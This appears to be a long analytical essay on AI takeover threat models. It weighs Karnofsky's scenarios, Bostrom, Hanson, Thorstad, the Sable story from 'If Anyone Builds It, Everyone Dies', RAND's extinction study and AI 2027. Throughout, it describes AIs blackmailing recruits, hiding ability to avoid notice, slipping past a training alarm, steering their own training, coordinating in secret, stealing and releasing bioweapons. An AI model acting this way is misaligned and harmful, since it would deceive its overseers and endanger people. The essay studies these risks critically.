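The AIs could recruit people through blackmail, deception, or sincere promises to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. They could give these allies valuable inventions or ways to make money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property in their own names. To the authorities, this would look like an ordinary business. The AIs could also threaten politicians or chief executives, who would be even more useful than other recruits.

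The AIs could also stay on their company's servers. If they found security holes there, they might make it look as though they were all working on the company's products while many of them were doing something else. If armies had already put AIs in charge of large numbers of drones, those AIs might simply defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

AIs with a safe base could make money, buy more computers and develop weapons, including biological ones. Karnofsky compares the base at this stage to a small country that others hesitate to attack because it could do them serious harm. People might know that the AIs wanted autonomy and had done some bad things, but still disagree about how dangerous they were.

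Running only a few AIs would not necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find some human helpers and build up its numbers from there. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting computers for trading.

The objection therefore fails if it means that a program cannot act in the physical world. But several steps in Karnofsky's account are harder than he suggests. He thinks the AIs could hide a huge population in a small space, perhaps underground, but large AI data centres now need gigawatts of power, which somebody has to supply and bill for. The AIs' human allies could also change their minds or talk to the police. Until robots can run power stations and chip factories, AIs that killed everyone would soon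 have nobody to repair their machines.

Karnofsky calls the scenarios speculative and offers them as examples of how a takeover might work. He thinks we would probably see warnings, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but points out that rebels tend to avoid hopeless fights and move quickly when they see a chance.

### What falling costs change

Karnofsky's numbers date from 2022. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the trends of the past decade by another ten years. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI software at least threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". After ten years, there would be ten billion times as much, so for every AI that can run today, people could run more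 copies than there are humans.

Spending cannot grow at that rate forever, so they also calculate costs without that growth. Better hardware and software alone would cut the cost of a given AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a fixed test score has recently fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year depending on the study.

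This helps Karnofsky's argument if training is cheap. Suppose the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run only 32,000 copies of it. If the cost of running a copy fell fourfold each year, the same money would pay for 300 million copies in less than seven years. It might take longer, because the most capable AIs may need far more computing power than older ones, and owners may prefer to use that power for research. In a contest such as cyber-attack and defence, both sides would also buy more as prices fell.

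Falling costs do less to support Bostrom's argument. Banks, armies and police forces could afford cheap AI as well as whoever built it first, and Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for contests in which only the best available model is good enough. A takeover would be such a contest, so whoever was ahead might still succeed with a model that nobody else had.

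### Limits on superintelligence

By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. Yet they say even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

Some of the limits they list come from physics and mathematics. No signal travels faster than light, computing takes energy, and no program can solve every mathematical problem. Other limits would matter more in a takeover. Experiments on living things, economies or the weather can go only as fast as the processes they study, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so no one can fully predict or control a complicated system.

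An AI that wanted a new biological weapon might therefore have to wait for cells to grow, and one that wanted a million drones would have to get somebody to build them. Meanwhile, people might notice. This is a good argument against stories in which a superintelligence wins within days by inventing a weapon nobody has thought of.

The limits on superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues list are a weak argument that people would be safe. The same limits apply to humans, and an AI only has to do better than its opponents. Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire even though he could not be in two places at once. Genewein and colleagues also admit that we cannot tell from their list whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

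### Hanson's case for many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, quotes his main reason, which is that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". To get that far ahead, a project would have to make many separate improvements faster than everyone else combined.

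Hanson also argues from the history of innovation. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that most innovation consists of many small advances and occasional larger ones. Judging by citation counts, he finds no academic field in which progress comes mostly from large advances. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture do enormously better than another.

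Later evidence is mixed. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in AI efficiency largely to many small changes, as Hanson would expect. But they also credit AI's recent success to scaling, or training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling is quite close to a single method for improving intelligence generally, because a larger model gets better at law, programming and chemistry at once. Many companies can also use this method, which supports Hanson's conclusion more than his reason for it.

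In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, because small groups with a new technology usually sell it to others and then lose their lead.

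A commenter replied that a project would only need to outproduce the parts of the world that could stop it, and that it might steal what it could not make. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company would be to get away with theft. His 10,000-fold figure is now out of date because AI projects have become much bigger, and a team with $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain.

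Kokotajlo makes a different reply in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), arguing that gradual progress can still let someone win. Bostrom's cyclists suggest one way this could happen. If AI ability doubles every 18 months, a project with a six-month lead is only about 26% ahead. If ability later doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable as its rival. The rival will make the same progress six months later, but that may be too late.

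This works only if rivals stay six months behind. They could steal the leader's methods, join forces against it or, as Bostrom says of powerful states, destroy a foreign project they could not acquire. Hanson's argument is therefore quite good evidence against an unknown group suddenly taking over the world, but weaker evidence against a leading company or country doing so after very fast growth.

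According to Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson also expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, with rulers who are unlikely to be very similar to us. Hanson disagrees with Bostrom mostly about how fast this would happen and whether one AI would do it alone.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether an AI's self-improvement could keep accelerating, even if its project had no rivals. The growth in Bostrom's example is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising as the AI gets better. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad's 2024 work for the point that sustaining such growth requires a strong assumption. They add that growth in nature usually meets an obstacle long before it becomes infinite, and its curve flattens into an S.

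Bostrom's own fraction implies that self-improvement does not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, the two cancel out and the AI improves at a constant rate. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting more intelligent. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out.

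Brundage's review has some evidence that they might run out quickly. Grace found surprisingly little sign that extra funding speeds up a technology's progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit AI, as it may limit human intelligence, and that this could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours.

Any such wall has turned out to be further away than a sceptic might have guessed in 2015. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio later led, as evidence that progress on many AI tests is accelerating. That progress came with a vast increase in computing power and money, so we can't infer from it how fast an AI could improve itself if both were fixed.

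The best reply to Thorstad is that Bostrom's argument doesn't need growth to go on forever. Growth could level off far above human ability, and a few fast doublings might be enough for a decisive lead. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AIs. Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that self-improvement naturally leads to an intelligence explosion, but it still allows for AI that is much more capable than people. It also does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument, in which each AI can stay at human level while the number of copies grows.

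### Would the copies act as one?

Karnofsky's argument is more vulnerable than Bostrom's to an objection Grace makes in her notes. All the copies of an AI might together be far more capable than humanity and still be unable to take over, because different people would own and direct them, as usually happens with a new technology. For example, if two companies sue each other and both use the same AI to prepare their cases, the copies are working for opposite sides.

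Karnofsky does not really answer this, because he assumes from the start that the AIs work together. On whether many companies and governments with AI would keep one another in check, he replies that the outcome depends on how many AIs there are compared with humans and what resources each side has. That is right if the AIs have already joined forces against people. He adds in a footnote that they could do so by opening email accounts and writing to one another, which explains how they could communicate but not why they would agree.

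AIs might cooperate with each other, since they can be exact copies, down to their memories, and AI agents coordinated without permission during the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But even exact copies can have incompatible goals. If two copies work for different employers and each tries to make its own employer as much money as possible, they have reason to compete, even though their goals are of the same kind. They could easily cooperate if both wanted the world to contain as many factories as possible, because it wouldn't matter to either which of them built the factories.

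Genewein and colleagues say a society of superintelligences could be either a vast collective of similar AIs that cooperate extremely closely, which they compare to the Borg in Star Trek, or a market in which very different AIs compete. They leave open which is more likely. In a market, AIs could split into factions as easily as human revolutionaries do, so Bostrom's argument about an AI having no disgruntled employees would no longer apply.

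People would also have AIs to guard servers and look for intruders. If those AIs stayed loyal, several hundred million hostile copies would face a comparable number of defenders, but if they changed sides, people would lose much of their protection. So Karnofsky's conclusion depends less on the number of copies than on how many of them share a goal that sets them against people.

### A limit on the gap

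On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman assume, as Bostrom does, that AI becomes harder to control the further it exceeds human ability.

A limit on AI capability would do much less to prevent Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AIs could all stay within the limit because none is much cleverer than a skilled human. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, and a model's score on that measure is the same whether one copy is running or a billion.

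## The takeover story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", and RAND's study of extinction

Karnofsky described several ways AIs might overpower people and called all of them speculative. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, and that people can know this in advance without knowing how the superintelligence would win.

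Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Soares is its president, and their pessimism predates the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. The book's title is meant literally, but with conditions. According to a sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, the claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon take aggressive action.

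### Predicting the loser but not the moves

The book distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, but nobody can predict where each of its molecules will end up. Similarly, an ordinary chess player playing Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, can predict that they will lose but not which moves will beat them. A player who could predict Stockfish's moves would be about as good as Stockfish, and would have no reason to expect to lose.

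Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it unreasonable to demand an exact account of how a superintelligence would win. They are right that the lack of such an account is little evidence of safety. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has repeatedly beaten strong players, and no superintelligence has ever competed against humanity. The closest thing to such a record in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This shows how quickly AI can pass through the whole range of human skill, at least in a game with fixed rules.

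Chess players also start with equal pieces. A casual player can beat Stockfish when Stockfish starts without its queen, but may lose twenty games in a row when it is missing only a rook. So a big enough head start can make up for worse play. Against a new AI, humanity would start with nearly all the pieces, including the armies, the power stations and the building that houses the AI's computers. Chess pieces can't change sides, but Cortés won people over, and if the AI could win over some of humanity's pieces in the same way, the comparison would again favour Yudkowsky and Soares.

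Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a less advanced society, unlike a chess player, doesn't know everything its opponent can do. Aztec soldiers who saw a Spanish ship arrive might have suspected that the strangers were dangerous, but could hardly have guessed that they carried sticks that killed at a distance. On the book's website, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* adds that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many inventions of the next hundred years, although people worked out the theory of some technologies, such as computers, long before anyone could build them.

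The Aztec example is less clear than it looks. If Kokotajlo is right about the conquest, guns played only a small part in the fighting, and the Aztecs most needed to foresee that their own neighbours would join the invaders. People can imagine that kind of political surprise in advance, so they have some chance of preparing for it, but much less chance of preparing for a weapon that depends on undiscovered science.

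### Sable

The middle part of the book tells a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic trains in the near future. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and gives it a large set of mathematical problems. Sable mostly thinks in long lists of numbers rather than in English. AI in Context, which retold the story in a 40-minute video, quotes the book's figures in a list of the changes it made. Each chip produces 100 of these lists a second, so the run produces

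100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion lists.

If each list counted as one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need more than 14,000 years to think them all.

During the run, Sable finds that it wants things Galvanic would not let it have. Galvanic has trained it not to escape and has set up an alarm, but Sable's way of thinking drifts so far from anything the company tested that the alarm never goes off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because a proof would draw attention. It solves some easier problems instead, in a way it hopes will make Galvanic's next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

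Later, copies of Sable work for Galvanic's customers and secretly cooperate, and one gets onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control. Sable gets money, partly by theft, and spends it on more computing power and human helpers, many of whom don't know they are working for an AI. It also tampers with the smaller model that Galvanic makes from it, so that this model serves Sable too.

At this stage Sable still needs people to run the power stations and make the chips. It causes a pandemic that kills a great many people and leaves the world short of workers. The survivors put AI in charge of more and more computers and robots, until the machines can keep themselves going without human help. Sable then makes itself far more intelligent, and humanity dies out as Sable uses the planet for its own purposes.

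In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write. They don't offer it as a forecast, and they mention other possible beginnings. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better method. In another, there is never a breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until, one ordinary day, AIs could push humans aside if they coordinated and tried. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they deliberately made Sable's rise slow and easy to follow. They think a real AI might go straight from its first training run to superintelligence.

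The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to contain evidence, but instead consists of vague theoretical arguments, parables and a long piece of fiction. This criticism is fair against anyone who finds Sable's story convincing in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their case has to rest on the earlier chapters, and they invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well.

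The main disagreement is about how to combine the probabilities of the possible stories. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 35% chance of coming true. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Sable has many other options. If an AI had twenty independent routes to power, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would work about 88% of the time. But the routes are probably not independent. Nearly all of them require the AI to obtain a lot of computing power without being stopped, so good security at data centres could close most of them at once. An AI whose first attempt failed might also face a much more careful opponent the next time.

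### How much of this AI could do by 2026

Nobody has caught an AI hiding a major proof as Sable does, but this is weak evidence that none has, because an AI that hid an ability well would look like one that lacked it. Sable's attempt to influence its own training has a small precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to something Anthropic's Claude tried in 2024, but describe Sable's version as much more sophisticated.

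The early steps towards money and computing power rely mostly on things AI agents could do in some form by 2026, such as doing paid work online, writing persuasive messages and finding weaknesses in software. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that many agents could coordinate an attack on another company's computers. Keeping such activity going for months without anyone tracing it would be harder. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control, and would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. The report came out before the break-in, so it is somewhat less reassuring.

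Three features of Sable go beyond the AI models people were using when the book came out. It has a long-term memory like a person's, it reasons in numbers that people cannot read, and it runs as a single mind that thinks better the more chips it has. AI in Context dropped the last two features from its video to show that the danger doesn't necessarily depend on a major breakthrough in how AI works. The video's Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, which makes the takeover harder to carry out because its makers can read the record of its planning and the copies have to send each other messages.

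To become independent of people, Sable would need technology that does not exist. Robots can do some factory work, but no group of robots can mine ore, make advanced chips, repair power lines and build more robots without human help. The last chapter of the story requires more such technology, including molecular machines and computers that use the energy output of a whole star. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call all the technologies in that chapter speculative "in a sense". They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than about any particular invention.

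### Thinking instead of experimenting

Genewein and colleagues list slow experiments among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* In their example, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Even an infinitely fast car would make it only three times as fast.

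The same calculation applies to research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. If a ten-year project takes one year of experiments and nine years of thinking, such an AI would finish it in just over a year, almost all of it spent waiting for results.

They reply that the tenth isn't fixed, because thought can replace some experiments. An AI might realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and untangle the results. If it couldn't decide between ten theories, it could sometimes build a device that works whichever of them is true. Engineers did something like this with early GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. People already plan differently when tests are expensive. Programmers try things out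 and fix what breaks, whereas the makers of a space probe think for years and then pack as many experiments into it as they can.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical example is Einstein. They think careful people could have accepted general relativity even before astronomers tested it during the 1919 solar eclipse, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. This shows that a good theorist needs fewer new observations than most people assume. But Einstein's approach worked partly because gravity follows simple laws and planets have little else acting on them. No equation of that kind predicts how a new drug will affect a human liver, because the effect depends on thousands of details that someone has to measure.

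The Human Genome Project, another of their examples, is less helpful to them. It finished $300 million under budget, and improved methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. But clever people working hard on the bottlenecks only shortened the project from fifteen years to thirteen. A superintelligence would presumably do much better, though the example doesn't show how much.

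Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AIs can learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. This is good evidence that AIs could learn with few real-world experiments in fields that already have accurate simulators. In biology or economics, an AI would first have to build the simulator and run experiments to check it. The need for experiments would therefore slow an AI much more in some fields than in others, and a plan that relied on persuasion, hacking and existing machines would be delayed least.

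### Prediction and control

Some systems are hard to predict for a different reason. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Suppose errors double every *d* days. Measurements that are *k* times more accurate then extend a forecast by

*d* × log₂ *k* days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about twenty days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about forty. More intelligence could improve the calculations, but it could not remove this limit. If human affairs are at all like the weather, no AI could plan a takeover years ahead the way a chess program plans a checkmate.

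A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI objects that an unpredictable system may still be controllable. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place by measuring and correcting it very fast. The reader thinks speed, good prediction and the power to intervene can partly replace one another, so a very fast controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions.

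This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible. Cortés couldn't have predicted that a Spanish force would land to arrest him, yet he coped with it. But the fusion reactor works because engineers surrounded the gas with sensors and magnets. An AI that could monitor and respond to people that well would already have a great deal of power over them. The reactor example is therefore more helpful for explaining how an AI could keep power than how it would gain power starting from one company's computers.

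### Machines made of molecules

The most disputed technology in that chapter of Sable's story is the self-replicating molecular machine. This device would be no bigger than a living cell and could copy itself and build other things by positioning molecules or single atoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that such machines can exist. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes, found in every living cell, read genetic instructions and assemble whatever protein the instructions describe.

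They think engineers could go well beyond this, because evolution can improve a design only through small changes that are useful at every step. In giraffes, for example, the nerve between the brain and the throat runs down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up. It is about fifteen feet long, and evolution has never rerouted it because that would take several changes at once. Proteins are also weak, because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between atoms in diamond or iron.

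Eric Drexler, an engineer, worked out many of the details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and hoping they fit together. Drexler proposed to put each brick in place. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he envisions programmable factories, the size of a desktop or larger, in which tiny devices build objects from a data file, as a 3D printer does, by guiding reactive molecules into position. One of his designs is a gear made of about 3,500 atoms. Robert Freitas later designed an artificial red blood cell that would carry 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. Such cells would let a person hold their breath for four hours. Nobody has built the gear or the blood cell.

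The best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996. He argued that any fingers used to place single atoms would also be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to fit in the space available and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already position molecules reliably. Those examples show that precise molecular assembly is possible in at least some cases. Smalley's response, that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted, is harder to dismiss.

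A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about machines that copy themselves in the open. They would have to carry all their tools, build themselves from common elements and live off chemical energy, so they would have much the same toolbox as bacteria. Humans can kill tigers because they have fires and forges, but they aren't born with them. The point about elements is weaker than it sounds, since carbon is common and diamond is made of it. The point about tools is better, because the existence of algae shows that self-copying machines are possible, but not that much stronger ones could copy themselves just as easily.

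People also disagree about how long it would take to develop manufacturing with atomic precision. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, thinks it is at least decades away, although it sees great promise in larger molecules designed with AI's help. Drexler is more hopeful in AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, because AI has made it much easier to engineer proteins, which could serve as parts for the first machines. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the estimate of decades applies to human effort and that a superintelligence would need far less time. They call this their best guess, and it depends on their view that experiments would not delay the AI for long.

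They also say that the book's argument does not need these machines, and the plot supports this, since Sable no longer depends on people by the time it has them. If molecular machines are impossible, an AI would have to rely on robots and ordinary factories. People can see a factory being built and refuse to supply it with electricity, so they would have more time and more ways to respond.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

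Yudkowsky and Soares think we can skip the question of how an AI would win. RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, devoted a May 2025 study to it, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

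A catastrophe that left survivors did not count. The team thought that a few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places, and the resulting winter would probably be milder than the one that followed the dinosaurs' asteroid.
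- **Engineered disease.** They could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach those too.
- **Deliberate overheating of the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but far stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear to them what an AI would contribute.

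The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep itself running without human maintainers. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people would lose its benefits, and recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

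His summary that extinction would be "very hard" for an AI is reasonable, but the findings are less comforting than that suggests. Only the nuclear war case clearly supported the hypothesis. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because little can be shown conclusively about a technology that nobody has built.

The requirement about maintainers is the study's most useful contribution. The team argues that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, leaving the AI unable to go after the survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently see the same obstacle, because Sable becomes independent of people before it gets rid of them. The two sides therefore disagree less about what an AI would need than about whether a patient one could get it. This makes progress in robotics better evidence about the risk of extinction than higher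 scores on mathematics tests.

The requirement about objectives is more doubtful. RAND's team says that none of the three threats would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it. But Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". RAND did not study an AI-run industry that grows until it leaves no room for farms, so its conclusion about intent does not apply to that case. Whether an AI would leave people enough to live on depends on its goals.

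### Taking power without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, objected to RAND's whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three threats RAND had picked. More importantly, it argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed, if it wanted to.

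A commenter replied that this moves the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately limited the study to extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but not of citing it to show that AI could not take over.

The Dutch figures also leave out that the bombing worked because a German army was already in the country and could bomb other cities. The occupation lasted only five years because Germany had not defeated everyone who could help the Dutch. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such rivals left. Gaining that advantage would take much more than one air raid, but still much less than killing every human on Earth.

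Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why extinction needs an argument of its own. People live in many places and conditions, and some can adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore show why every attempt to intervene, survive or adapt would fail. Permanent disempowerment is close to Bales's disenfranchisement, but with no realistic way back. It could come about without a disaster, through gradual delegation, while people remained alive and even prosperous.

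Two of RAND's four requirements therefore don't apply if the question is whether an AI could gain decisive power. The AI would not need extinction as its objective, since very different aims could give it a reason to want control. It also wouldn't need to run without people, because the people it ruled could maintain its machines, as the people of Tenochtitlan fed Cortés's men while he held their emperor hostage. It would still need control over important physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive people, and it would need both for longer, since living subjects can learn and organise. As long as it relied on people to run the power stations, they could threaten to stop work. The force of that threat would depend on whether enough of them could agree to carry it out, and on how many of their jobs machines had already taken over.

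## Economic power: the robot economy in AI 2027 and gradual handover

An AI that relies on people to run its power stations has to keep them willing to work. It would not need them in a robot economy, where machines mine the ore, build the factories and repair one another. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people build such an economy for AI systems before any open conflict, partly to get rich and partly because they fear a foreign rival.

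Daniel Kokotajlo published AI 2027 in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI does most of its research. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the current model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

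Agent-5 never escapes, unlike Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Lifland explained why on the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies own most of the world's suitable chips, so an escaped AI would have few to run on, and people who spotted it would unite against it. An AI that stays at the company gets to advise its managers and then the government.

By the end of 2027 in the scenario, cabinet members, generals and powerful members of Congress talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It gains influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

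### A million robots a month

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where an AI plans everything and officials waive most of the rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs come to build the factories, and Agent-5 tells them what to do through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

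Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double their output in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes them grow faster.

In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a joint successor called Consensus-1. It serves the AIs, though people believe it serves them. Most humans now live on a generous state income or go through the motions of their old jobs. By early 2030, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

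Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, before anyone has built the robots. He says the AI waits more than two years because it loses little by waiting and wants to be very sure it can survive without people, an ability that was also one of RAND's conditions for extinction. But at the end of 2027 people could probably still shut the AI down if they tried. Agent-5's power at that stage depends on their trust, which a scandal could destroy. By 2029 it has factories and armed drones that it would keep even after a scandal.

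A million robots a month would be about 24 times current sales of industrial robots. According to the consultancy Deloitte, companies have bought about 500,000 new ones a year since 2021, with hardly any growth. The scenario reaches a million a month by converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War. There is probably enough metal and machinery for that, since carmakers already build far more than a million vehicles a month. The speed is harder to believe, because Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach a bomber an hour until 1944.

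### How the dates have moved

When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2027, but he had moved it later by the time they published. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was close to the single most likely year at publication, and that the team members' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. It now tracks the automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

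AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, it would arrive in 2030, about two years later than in *AI 2027*. If later events then followed at the same intervals as in *AI 2027*, the zones would be making a million robots a month around 2031.

So far the scenario has predicted progress in programming quite well and politics less well. The team says China has apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does by mid-2026 in the story. This matters for the robot economy because fear of a united, fast-moving China is the main reason the Americans in the story give Agent-5 their weapons factories. The robots come later in the story, so we can't learn much about them from the revisions.

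### Buterin's objection: defences would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts the scenario's dates but leaves them aside. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, which is odd in a world that is supposed to have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

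He gives rough numbers for airborne disease. Better air could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, the total is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

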